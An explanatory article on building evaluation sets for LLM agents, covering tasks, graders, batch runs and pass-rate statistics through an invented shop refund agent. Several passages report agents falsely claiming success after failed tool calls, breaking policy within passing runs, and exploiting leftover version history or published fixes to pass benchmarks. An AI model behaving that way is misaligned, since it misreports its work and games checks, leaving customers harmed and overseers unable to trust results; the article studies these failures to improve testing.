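# Building evaluation sets for LLM agents: failure analysis, clustering and synthetic test inputs

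## What is an evaluation set for an LLM agent?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM combined with software that lets it call tools, such as a database query or a payment function, read the results, and continue over several steps until the job is finished. An evaluation set for an agent is a collection of test cases, each with a way to judge success, that a development team reruns whenever it changes the agent, for example by switching models, rewording an instruction or adding a tool. Practitioners usually shorten "evaluation" to "eval". An evaluation set resembles a test suite for ordinary software, except that an agent may act differently on the same input twice, and more than one way of acting may be right.

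Teams can get quite far without an evaluation set. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an early stage in which developers try the agent by hand and trust their impressions. Problems tend to start after launch, when users report that the agent feels worse since the last change and the team has no way to check whether they are right.

### One task for a shop agent

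A customer-service agent for an online shop might look up orders, apply the shop's refund policy, and then either issue a refund or hand the conversation to a member of staff. The invented test case below follows the layout of the retail tasks that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote for *τ-bench*, a public collection of customer-service tests.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Customer's message | "The kettle from order 4417 leaks. I'd like my money back, please." |
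| What the customer will answer if asked | E-mail address and postcode; yes to a refund on the original card |
| Database before the run | Order 4417: one kettle at €39, one toaster at €45, card payment, delivery on 2 March. No refunds. The test clock stands at 14 March |
| Refund policy | Check e-mail address and postcode first. Refund items up to 30 days after delivery, to the original means of payment. State the amount and wait for the customer's yes. Hand refunds above €100 to a person |
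| Tools | `find_customer`, `get_order`, `issue_refund`, `hand_over` |
| Expected end state | One new refund of €39 for the kettle, to the card. All other records as before |
| Graders | Code compares the final database with the expected one. Code checks that `find_customer` ran before `issue_refund`. A language model judges whether the customer agreed to the amount first and whether the agent described the policy correctly |

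Together, these make up a task: a starting input, an environment and a criterion of success. Because the conversation has several turns, somebody has to play the customer. In automated tests, this is usually a second language model, called a simulated user. The row with the customer's answers is needed because, if the instruction leaves the means of payment open, the simulated user may choose a different one each time, and an agent that did everything right will fail some of the runs. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues worded each customer instruction so that the policy allowed only one end state.

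A trial is one attempt by the agent at one task. The trace, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the full record of that attempt. It includes the final reply and every message, tool call and tool result before it. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends. In the kettle task, that is the contents of the shop's refund records. A grader is the code, model or person that decides whether the trial passed. A task can have several graders, in which case the team has to decide whether a trial must satisfy all of them.

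The evaluation harness is the software that runs the tasks, records the traces, applies the graders and adds up the results. It also has to restore the database before every trial. Otherwise the refund from the first trial is still there in the second, and the agent may correctly refuse to issue it again. The word "harness" causes some confusion because OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses it for the prompts, tools and control software around the model, which are parts of the agent itself. Anthropic calls these the "agent harness" and the testing software the "evaluation harness".

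The kettle refund is an easy case that a finished agent should pass every time. It belongs in the regression set, which holds tasks the agent should keep passing. A drop in the score there is a sign that a change has broken something. The capability set holds tasks the agent still often fails. A customer who wants refunds on three orders at once, one past the deadline and another above €100, is a better candidate for that set. Anthropic recommends that a capability set start with a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement, and that a regression set stay close to 100%. Once the agent handles the three-order customer reliably, that task can move to the regression set.

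### Checking the outcome apart from the agent's words

Suppose the agent ends the conversation with "I've refunded €39 to your card," but `issue_refund` returned an error two steps earlier and the database contains no refund. A grader that reads only the closing message will pass this trial, while the database comparison will correctly fail it because the customer hasn't received the refund.

Agents that fail a task often claim to have completed it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) analysed 9,876 published runs by eight families of models on τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. In 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 48% of those on retail tasks, the agent's last message claimed a success that had not happened. Advani classified the messages by searching for typical phrases, and a manual check of 200 messages agreed with the classification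 in 91.5% of cases. Across all three domains, 616 runs, or about 6%, ended in a false claim of success. In the third domain, telecom, such claims made up only 3% of failures. Advani suggests this may be because the simulated customer there can check the state of the system independently, but treats the explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on a single domain and 15 cases.

A correct database doesn't show that the agent followed the policy either. The agent could refund the kettle without asking for the postcode, or without waiting for the customer to confirm, and still leave the database in the expected state. Yao and colleagues' scoring compares databases and searches the agent's messages for required facts. They acknowledged that an agent can get full marks even if it breaks the policy by making a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026),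 in *Beyond Task Completion*, estimated how often such scoring misses violations. They ran three models on τ-bench and had a language model audit the runs for policy breaches, false statements to the customer and disregard of the customer's wishes. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one such violation. These figures depend on the auditing model's verdicts, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of its exact size.

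For the kettle task, this means that the database comparison grades the outcome, and the other graders check the trace for the few things the policy requires along the way.

### Three kinds of grader

Code is the cheapest grader, and it gives the same result every time. It suits any condition that a fixed rule can check. Husain and Shankar's FAQ *AI Evals* gives the example of testing an assistant that manages contacts by asking it to add one, then querying the database for exactly one matching record. No human needs to label anything first. However, code rejects correct answers in a form its writer did not expect. Anthropic reports that a grader on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark, marked "96.12" as wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Similarly, a check that searches for "€39" in the shop agent's reply would reject "39 euros".

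A language model used as a grader, or LLM judge, can check whether a statement, such as an agent's explanation of the 30-day rule, is accurate however it is phrased. But its verdicts can be wrong, and a confident tone in the trace can mislead it. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones, using five different prompts, and in a further test gave some of the models the full task specification. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. No combination scored above 0.65. The judges rated runs in which the agent admitted failure as worse than runs in which it claimed a success that had not happened. They read traces and did not have the final database, so the result does not count against LLM judges for every purpose, but it is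 a good reason to use code to check whether a refund exists.

People are the third kind of grader. An expert in the shop's refund rules can notice things that nobody thought to put in a rule or a prompt, and teams check an LLM judge's accuracy against experts' verdicts. But experts are too slow and expensive to read every trace after every change, so they mostly read samples. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) recommends that an expert regularly audit the LLM judge and read logs of the system's behaviour directly.

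### Benchmarks and product evaluation sets

τ-bench is a benchmark: a shared set of tasks on which researchers and companies compare models. An evaluation set for the shop agent has a narrower purpose. It tests one application, including its prompts, its tools and the code around the model, against what this particular shop wants. OpenAI's guide for businesses calls the first kind "frontier evals" and the second "contextual evals".

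Benchmark scores can help a team choose a model to start from, but they are little help in judging the finished product. Husain and Shankar illustrate this with an agent that cancels orders. Its developers need to know whether it picks the right order and whether it waits for the cancellation to succeed before telling the customer that it has. A test of graduate-level science doesn't measure either of these, and it has no access to the company's systems. Even the retail tasks in τ-bench, which resemble the shop's daily business, come with their own policy, so an agent could do well on them and still ignore the €100 limit.

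The US standards agency NIST makes a similar point in general terms. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, describes automated benchmark evaluations as a common instrument that is useful when time or expertise is short but cannot meet every evaluation objective. The shop's own set is limited too, because a pass rate of 85% on it is meaningful to the shop but cannot be compared with another company's 85%.

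### Why agents are harder to test than single answers

Testing a single answer takes a question, a reply and a way to grade the reply. Several things make agents harder to test this way.

An agent's early errors affect its later steps. If the shop agent opens the wrong order at its second step, it can do everything afterwards correctly and still refund the wrong item. Even a failed step that changes nothing in the environment makes success less likely, because the failed call and its error message stay in the text that the model reads before each further decision. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, measured this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores. They took unfinished runs and inserted failed actions with their error messages into the history, without changing the state of the household or the number of remaining actions. One inserted failure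 lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Part of this drop came from the longer history, since neutral text of the same length also lowered the rate, but the failures lowered it by a further 1.9 to 3.8 points. Somebody who reads a failed trace from the end may therefore be looking at a consequence of an earlier mistake.

Agents also change the systems they work in. A developer can discard a chatbot's bad answer, but a mistaken refund moves money, so the tests need a copy of the shop's database that the agent can safely alter. Each trial also needs a clean copy, with nothing left over from earlier trials. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by looking through the code's version history, which contained work from earlier trials.

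An agent can usually complete a task correctly in several ways. The shop agent may ask for the postcode before or after it asks which item is faulty, and it may look at an order once or twice. *AgentLens* (2026), a method for scoring programming agents, merges two or more passing runs into a branching structure and compares new runs with that, because one reference run cannot represent all the valid strategies for a task. Anthropic's simpler advice is to grade what the agent produced and not the path it took, since tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls break too easily. The exception is when the policy itself prescribes an order. The identity check has to come before the refund, so a test should require that order but nothing else about the path.

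Sometimes an agent solves a task in a way its designer never considered. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench through a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the criterion as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. An airline might see it differently. In such cases, the company has to decide what its policy is meant to allow, because a grader can't decide that for it.

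Finally, an agent's score can vary between runs even when the agent has not changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that scores on one benchmark of programming tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, so a small rise after a change to the agent may be due to chance.

### The working cycle

A team rarely writes a good evaluation set in one go, because it does not yet know how its agent will fail. It usually builds the set in repeated rounds. The team runs the agent on some initial tasks, and people read the traces and note what went wrong. They group the notes into failure modes, which are recurring kinds of error described clearly enough to tell whether a given trace shows them. The team then adds new tests for the failure modes that matter and reruns the whole set after the next change to the agent.

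OpenAI's business guide calls much the same loop "specify, measure, improve", and Husain and Shankar also start with traces and turn the important failures into tests. Their advice draws on experience with many teams, but OpenAI sells models, Husain and Shankar sell a course, and neither text compares teams that follow the loop with teams that don't.

In one round of the loop, someone at the shop might read 40 failed traces and find that in nine of them `issue_refund` returned an error and the agent told the customer that the money was on its way. The developers would then change the agent's instructions and add a task that makes the refund tool fail. The agent passes only if it tells the customer that the refund did not go through and hands the case to a person.

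## Where do the first test cases come from?

A team starting an evaluation set usually has some material already. Before each release, somebody at the shop probably types the same few requests into the agent, such as a simple refund, a question about a late parcel and a refund above the limit. Anthropic recommends turning these manual checks into the first tasks, along with users' most common requests. If the agent is already in use, the bug tracker and support queue contain failures that customers have reported, and Anthropic suggests starting with those that affect users most.

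Manual checks can be hard to write down because people often make them by feel. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on LLMs. Twelve said they begin with informal "vibe checks", but only three could explain with any clarity what these involve. One designer of a writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, entered the results in a spreadsheet and gave each a mark out of ten, which is already close to an evaluation set. Others admitted to testing only cases where everything goes smoothly, or had trouble imagining what users would ask.

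Customer complaints correct for some of this, but Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse and leans towards severe problems. At the shop it would also lean towards refunds that the agent wrongly refused, since a customer who wrongly receives €60 is unlikely to complain. Somebody has to go through the refund records to find refunds that the agent should not have paid.

LangChain's *How we build evals for Deep Agents* describes three more sources. LangChain makes software for building and testing agents. Its staff use their own agents every day and turn the errors they find into tests. They also adapt selected tasks from public benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench 2.0 for command-line work and BFCL for tool calls, and write other tests by hand for behaviour they consider important. The shop's employees could likewise look for errors by placing and returning test orders. They could borrow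 conversations from τ-bench's retail tasks, but would have to rewrite each one to fit the shop's policy, tools and records. Hand-written tests are useful for rare but expensive events, such as a customer asking for a refund to somebody else's card.

LangChain warns against adding tests indiscriminately. When a test fails, developers tend to adjust the agent's instructions until it passes, so even tests of things that hardly matter in real use influence how the agent behaves. LangChain therefore documents what each test measures and groups tests by ability, such as retrieval or tool use, instead of by where they came from. It leaves tests of the surrounding software out of the score because every model passes them.

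### Why 20 to 50 tasks can be enough

In its guide of January 2026, Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It says that teams often put off building a set because they think they need hundreds of tasks, but that a small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. If a new instruction raises the shop agent's score from 16 passes out of 40 to 28, 40 tasks are enough to show the improvement. Later, when a typical change moves the score by two percentage points, the same 40 tasks will be of little help, because a single task counts for 2.5 points. The team then needs a larger and harder set.

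The range comes from Anthropic's experience with its own teams and customers, and the guide doesn't compare teams that started with smaller or larger sets. Husain and Shankar report in *AI Evals* that sets for repeated use often grow to 100 examples or more. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's advice, because it describes a later stage.

Anthropic also argues that test cases get harder to write the longer a team waits. Early in development, the team can turn product requirements fairly directly into test cases. After a year of changes, it may have to work out from the running system what the system was supposed to do.

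### How teams evaluate agents in practice

Many teams with agents in use have no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production*, and 15 of them had none. Those teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of the agent on live users. Of the five teams that had built a set, one started from scratch with answers labelled by experts. The other four used existing test cases, logs and support tickets, much the same sources Anthropic recommends.

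The survey also asked how people check their agents' work, and respondents could choose more than one method. Of the 31 who answered, 23 (74%) chose human review, 16 (52%) an LLM judge and 13 (42%) fixed rules. All the interviewed teams that used an LLM judge combined it with human review, for example by sending cases to an expert when the judge's confidence was low.

The interviews give some reasons why these sets are missing. Regulated industries have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Another team gives each client different tools and dialogue, so no single set fits every client. Some mistakes are also found very late. One team, whose agent handles insurance, learned of errors only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

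LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey with 1,340 responses from November and December 2025, found somewhat more testing than the interviews did. In the survey, 52.4% of respondents said their organisation runs evaluations on test sets before deployment. Among those with agents in production, 22.8% did not evaluate at all. The results may differ partly because Pan and colleagues counted only curated tasks with expected outputs. The samples also differ, and neither is representative. LangChain sells evaluation tools and ran an open survey, while Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own networks and caution against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

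In LangChain's survey, about 89% of organisations had some way of observing what their agents do, and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls. Many teams without a test set therefore probably have recorded failures they can use to build one.

### What makes a task sound

A support ticket needs some work before it can be used as a task. Anthropic's test for a good task is whether two experts in the field would independently agree on whether a trial passed. The invented example below shows a first attempt that fails this test and a repaired version.

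| Part | Vague version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | "I bought a coffee grinder a while ago and don't like it. Can I get my money back?" | "The coffee grinder from order 4582 is too loud for me. I'd like my money back." |
| What the customer will answer if asked | Not specified | E-mail address and postcode; accepts a refusal once the agent explains it; declines to speak to a person |
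| Database before the run | An order with a coffee grinder | Order 4582: one grinder at €64, card payment, delivery on 10 March. The test clock stands at 14 April |
| Policy on late requests | Refund items up to 30 days after delivery | The same, plus: after 30 days, refuse, give the reason and offer to hand over to a person |
| Criterion of success | The agent handles the request appropriately | No attempt to issue a refund and no change to any record. The agent says that the 30 days have passed and offers a handover |

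With the vague version, one expert might accept a refund as a gesture of goodwill, another might fail the agent for ignoring the deadline, and a third might expect it to call a colleague. The task is poorly worded, but the shop had also never decided what should happen after day 30. It has to set a rule first, then put it in both the agent's instructions and the grader, so that the agent isn't tested on a rule it was never given.

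This kind of mistake also occurs in well-known benchmarks. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench which found that an agent could fail through no fault of its own if it was asked for a script but not told where to save it, and the tests checked only one location. The research organisation METR found tasks whose instructions were to reach a certain score, although the grader required a higher one. As a result, models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored them.

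To catch such errors, Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, meaning a known working answer that passes all the graders. For the coffee grinder, a developer could write out a short run in which the agent checks the customer's identity, looks up the order, refuses the refund with the correct reason and offers a handover. If this run fails, something is wrong with the task. There is usually also something wrong with the task if a strong model fails it in all of many trials.

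A reference solution shows only that the graders accept good work. They must also reject bad work, so Husain and Shankar advise testing every condition in a code-based grader on examples that should pass and examples that should fail. This is especially important for the coffee grinder case because the correct final database is identical to the initial one. If the agent crashes before its first reply, the database comparison will still pass, and only the check on the agent's explanation can fail the run. The developer should therefore test the graders on an empty run as well as on one that refunds the €64.

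*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) divides what can go wrong into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. A test has task validity if an agent succeeds at the task exactly when it has the ability being tested. The test would lack this if the shop agent could read the expected answer in a leftover file. A test has outcome validity if the grader reports success exactly when the agent has succeeded, so a test whose grader passes every empty run lacks it.

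Faulty tasks can badly distort a score. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, the benchmark with the overly strict number matching. A researcher also found ambiguous instructions and tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. After corrections and a switch to a less restrictive agent harness, the score rose to 95%. Because the harness also changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from fixing the tasks and graders.

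### Testing both sides of a rule

Suppose the shop's first 40 tasks all come from customers who should have received a refund and didn't. An agent that refunds everybody would pass all of them. If the developers keep adjusting their agent to raise its score on these tasks, they may well end up with one that refunds almost everybody.

Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in its Claude.ai assistant. The team wanted the model to search when a question required it, but not otherwise. A model that searches for almost everything would have scored well on a test set containing only questions that require a search. The team therefore also included questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple, alongside questions that call for a search, such as today's weather. Anthropic reports that finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts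 and the tests.

For the shop agent, the leaking kettle and the loud coffee grinder are such a pair. Pairs close to a limit are especially useful, such as deliveries 30 and 31 days ago, or refunds of €100 and €101. The two tasks should otherwise be as similar as possible, so that an agent can't pass both by reacting to an unrelated detail. Handovers need pairs too, because an agent that passes every difficult customer to a person may look very safe but save the staff no work.

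A balanced set doesn't match the shop's real traffic, where justified refund requests may far outnumber late ones. Its pass rate therefore doesn't estimate the share of real customers the agent serves correctly.

### Grading the result or the path

The kettle task's grader checks the final database and whether the agent identified the customer before issuing the refund. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, but its sample graders for a refund conversation include required calls to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation. The sample is meant to illustrate the available graders, not to recommend a minimum, but it shows that the advice allows a few required actions. Cao and colleagues, who found many policy breaches among apparent successes, take a stricter view, arguing that a production system must reject a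 completed task if the agent broke the rules to complete it.

Several tools have built-in checks that compare an agent's tool calls with a list of expected calls. *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), defines three. An exact match allows no missing, additional or reordered calls. An in-order match requires all the expected calls in the given order but allows others in between. An any-order match requires all the expected calls in any order and also allows others. *I tried the batch evaluation (Preview) of AgentCore Evaluations* (Jinno, 2026) explains that Amazon's AgentCore service has the same three options.

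The table applies them to the kettle refund. In the first three columns of results, the expected calls are `find_customer`, `get_order` and `issue_refund`. The last column uses an in-order match with a shorter list of expected calls.

| Calls made by the agent | Exact | In order | Any order | In order, only `find_customer` and `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `find_customer`, `get_order`, `issue_refund` | pass | pass | pass | pass |
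| `find_customer`, `get_order`, `get_order`, `issue_refund` | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| `get_order`, `find_customer`, `issue_refund` | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| `get_order`, `issue_refund`, `find_customer` | fail | fail | pass | fail |

Only the last trial breaks the rule that the identity check must precede the refund. The exact match rejects that trial, but it also rejects two harmless ones. The any-order match wrongly accepts the last trial. The short in-order list gives the right result for every trial because it contains only the two calls whose order matters.

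An exact match makes sense when the procedure itself is the requirement. ADK recommends it when any deviation in tool, arguments or order should count as a failure. It is also ADK's default, so a team that doesn't choose a match type gets the strictest one. An in-order match suits prerequisites, such as the identity check. An any-order match suits independent lookups, such as ADK's example of an agent that sends five search queries whose order doesn't matter. If the policy doesn't specify the path, it is enough to check the final state and the agent's statements to the customer.

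The names of these checks vary between products. In LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations*, the "superset" mode requires certain calls and allows others, much like ADK's any-order match. The "subset" mode fails an agent that makes any call outside the list. In the coffee grinder case, if the agent tries to issue a refund and the payment tool returns an error, the database stays unchanged and the comparison passes, but a subset check without `issue_refund` on its list would catch the attempt. LangChain's checks also compare the arguments of each call by default, which is useful for a refund amount but probably too strict for a free-text note to a colleague.

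Teams can also use the agent's path to measure efficiency without requiring a particular path for a pass. LangChain's guide to its own tests gives the example of a question about the local time and weather. An ideal run takes 4 steps, 4 tool calls and about 8 seconds. Another run gives the same correct answer after 6 steps, 5 tool calls and 14 seconds. Both pass, but the second takes about 1.75 times as long, which may matter when a team is choosing between models that are both accurate enough.

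### Writing tests before the feature exists

Anthropic recommends eval-driven development, in which a team writes tasks for a planned ability before the agent has it, then works on the agent until it passes. One argument for this is that writing tests forces people to be specific. Two engineers can read the same feature description and interpret the difficult cases differently, which they will discover when they try to agree on what passes. Early tests also help with features that depend on better models. Anthropic often builds features that work only moderately well today because it expects models to improve within months. If the tests already exist, the team can run them on the day a new model appears and see which features now work well.

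Husain and Shankar say "Generally no" to working this way. They argue that ordinary software tends to fail in predictable ways, while an LLM can fail in too many ways to list in advance. A team that tries to list them may get stuck deciding what to test, or build graders for problems that never occur. Those graders can take a lot of work, since they estimate that an LLM judge requires more than 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance. They prefer to read traces first, which they call error analysis, and then write graders for the errors they find.

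They also point out that people's standards change as they read conversations, which researchers call criteria drift. In their example, a support agent transfers refund requests to a person, as the policy requires, and the team realises how much this frustrates customers only after reading several conversations. A test written beforehand would have passed all of those conversations.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng takes a position closer to Husain and Shankar's in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*. He suggests quickly building a prototype, examining a handful of outputs by hand, and only then deciding what to measure. An agent that enters invoices into a database might get the due date, amount or currency wrong, or mistake the payer's address for the biller's. Examining a few real outputs shows which of these errors are worth testing for.

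Practitioners' views differ too. A software engineer interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said that evaluation tools must be in place before a team starts on the functionality. A researcher at another company said she did not know what "good" looks like before a release. The two views are compatible, because a team can set up its evaluation harness early and still wait for real outputs before it settles the criteria.

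The two sides are also closer in the larger dispute than they first appear. Husain and Shankar make an exception for constraints where success is clear in advance, such as never mentioning competitors, and the shop's €100 limit is one of these. Anthropic wants the first 20 to 50 tasks to come from real failures, and it began developing its programming agent, Claude Code, with feedback from employees and users and added formal tests later. The two sides still disagree about planned features whose quality is a matter of judgement. Anthropic would write tests for these to work out what the team wants, while Husain and Shankar expect the team to work that out by reading outputs. Neither side compares teams that used the two approaches.

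If the shop planned to let its agent offer vouchers instead of refunds, it could write some tasks straight away. Code can easily check that the voucher has the right value, that the customer agreed to it, and that no card refund followed. The team will probably need to read some conversations before it can judge whether the agent offers the voucher at a good moment or comes across as pushy.

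## How is the set run in batch, and what does the score mean?

A batch run puts one version of the agent through every task in the evaluation set and adds up the results. Suppose the shop's set has grown to 100 tasks and a developer has just reworded the agent's instruction on late refunds. Testing the change takes six steps:

1. The developer fixes everything that must stay the same during the run: the agent's version, the model and its settings, the tasks and the graders.
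2. For each trial, the evaluation harness creates a fresh copy of the shop's database, sets the test clock and starts a new simulated customer.
3. The harness runs several trials at once.
4. It saves each trace and final database, along with the running time, the cost and any technical errors.
5. The graders check each trial, and the harness works out a verdict per trial and a pass rate for the set.
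6. The developer compares the results with those of the previous version, task by task. People then read the failed traces and, if there are many, group them.

Running trials in parallel saves a lot of time, but running too many at once can itself cause failures. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, runs four trials at a time to avoid overloading the machine or exceeding the model provider's request limits.

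Some platforms also use "batch evaluation" to mean grading stored sessions with real customers. The graders only read what the agent in use has already done, so the results can't show whether the new instruction is better. Replaying the old customer messages to the new version doesn't solve this, because each message after the first was a reply to what the old version had said. Stored sessions also lack an expected end state, but graders can still check rules that are visible in the trace, such as whether the identity check came before the refund. Below, a batch run always means new trials.

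### Clean environments and resource limits

An agent that finds traces of earlier work can pass a task without solving it, as Anthropic's models did when they read the version history left by earlier trials. Cursor, a company that sells a programming agent, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs. In 63% of its successful runs, Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Liu and Han (2026) had to discard their early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* because two families of models had fetched the published fix from the web in 71% of their trials. The shop agent might find a colleague's note on the same test case if the harness restores the order database but not the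 ticket system.

Shared resources can also make trials fail together. If the test payment server is down for two minutes, ten refunds may fail for the same reason, unrelated to the agent. Anthropic points out that such trials are not independent, which makes the score less reliable than one from the same number of independent trials.

The resources available to each trial affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with everything else kept the same. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped a trial as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the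 crashed trials would have failed anyway. Above that level, the agent solved more tasks because it could use methods that the limit had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic concludes that leaderboard differences below 3 points deserve scepticism unless the setups match.

Time limits can matter even more. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. With the standard limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one agent harness than in another. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, so the standard score had largely measured speed.

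These measurements come from programming tasks, and a shop agent needs far less memory. But it waits for a model provider and several test servers, and a slow reply could push a correct refund past the time limit. Both versions of the agent should run under the same limits, preferably at the same time of day. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the hour, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it hasn't measured this formally.

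### Which failed trials count?

A trial should count against the agent if the agent gets stuck in a loop, but not if the trial crashes because the test database did not start. *InfraBench* (2026), where agents repair computer systems, reruns trials that fail during setup and does not score those failures. Once the agent starts work, every failure counts, including any caused by damage the agent does to its own environment, since otherwise an agent could get a second attempt by breaking things. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which tests customer-support agents, also excludes later faults outside the agent's control, such as an outage at the model provider that lasts more than 90 seconds. If the support agent itself crashes halfway through a ticket, it fails.

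Many trials may be interrupted. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) needed 768 scored runs and had to continue or replace 341 others because of provider failures, cancellations and similar faults. It chose which runs to count by their completion time and status, never by their scores. This is sensible because rerunning only disappointing trials would push the score up.

Leaving trials out changes the pass rate too. If 75 of the shop's 100 trials pass and 6 are lost to server faults, the pass rate is 75% of all trials or about 80% of the valid ones. *TerminalWorld* reports both kinds of pass rate. Rerunning the 6 is better, especially if they all come from the same kind of task. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If the missing tasks are harder than the rest, leaving them out makes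 the score too high.

### pass@k and pass^k

Even in a perfect environment, the shop agent may pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next. Two measures describe this. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For a task that the agent passes with probability p, and with independent trials:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

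With p = 0.75 and three trials, pass@3 is about 0.98 and pass^3 about 0.42. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one good answer is enough, such as a program that proposes several solutions, and pass^k where users expect reliable behaviour every time. The shop should use pass^k, because each customer's refund has to be right the first time.

For a whole set, the harness has to calculate the measure for each task first and then take the average, because putting the average pass rate into these formulas gives the wrong result. Suppose the agent always passes half of the tasks and passes each of the others with probability 0.5. Its average pass rate is again 75%, but its pass^3 is (1 + 0.125)/2, or 56%.

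If a task has m trials and c of them pass, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives these estimates:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of m. If the kettle refund passes in four of five trials, there are ten ways to choose three of the five, and four of these contain only passes, so pass^3 is 0.4.

In the same paper, the measures differ widely for one programming agent, which solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If every task had the same 34.4% chance, only about 0.5% would pass five times in a row, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and nearly always failed on others. If the shop knew this before launch, it could let the agent handle the kinds of request it solves dependably and send the others to staff.

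### How precise is a pass rate?

Suppose that 80 of the 100 tasks pass in a single run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a set as a random sample from a much larger collection of possible tasks. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another, is then:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04

The standard error is 4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the result is 80% plus or minus about 8 points.

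However, the shop chose its tasks from failures and from cases close to a policy limit, not at random. The interval therefore describes only roughly how the score might change with another 100 tasks chosen the same way.

The interval is also too narrow if many tasks resemble one another. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. If the shop's 100 tasks were 20 situations, each worded five ways, an agent that misunderstood the refund deadline might fail all five versions of a late request. In the extreme case where all five versions of each situation always pass or fail together, the set would be only as precise as one of 20 tasks, and the margin would grow from 8 points to almost 18.

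Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the formula is unreliable below a few hundred tasks. In their simulations with 100 tasks, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious when an agent passes every task. If it passes 40 out of 40, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if failure were impossible. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, either of which takes only a few lines of code. For the same result, the Wilson interval is 91% to 100%. Most product sets are small enough for this advice to apply.

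### More tasks or more trials?

A team with a budget for 400 trials can run 400 tasks once or 100 tasks four times. Miller separates the variance of a score into two parts:

SE² = (B + W/K)/n

B is the variance between tasks, because some are harder than others. W is the average variance between trials of the same task, K is the number of trials per task, and n is the number of tasks. Repeating trials reduces only the second part. In Miller's worked example, the agent's chance of passing is spread evenly over the tasks from 0 to 1, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. This gives the following standard errors:

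| Design | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 trial each | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 tasks, 4 trials each | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 100 tasks, unlimited trials | – | 2.9 points |
| 400 tasks, 1 trial each | 400 | 2.5 points |

New tasks improve precision more than repeats do, if they really differ from the old ones. But they take work to write, whereas a repeat needs only computing time. A common mistake is to treat 100 tasks with four trials each as 400 independent results, which would make the score look as precise as in the last row.

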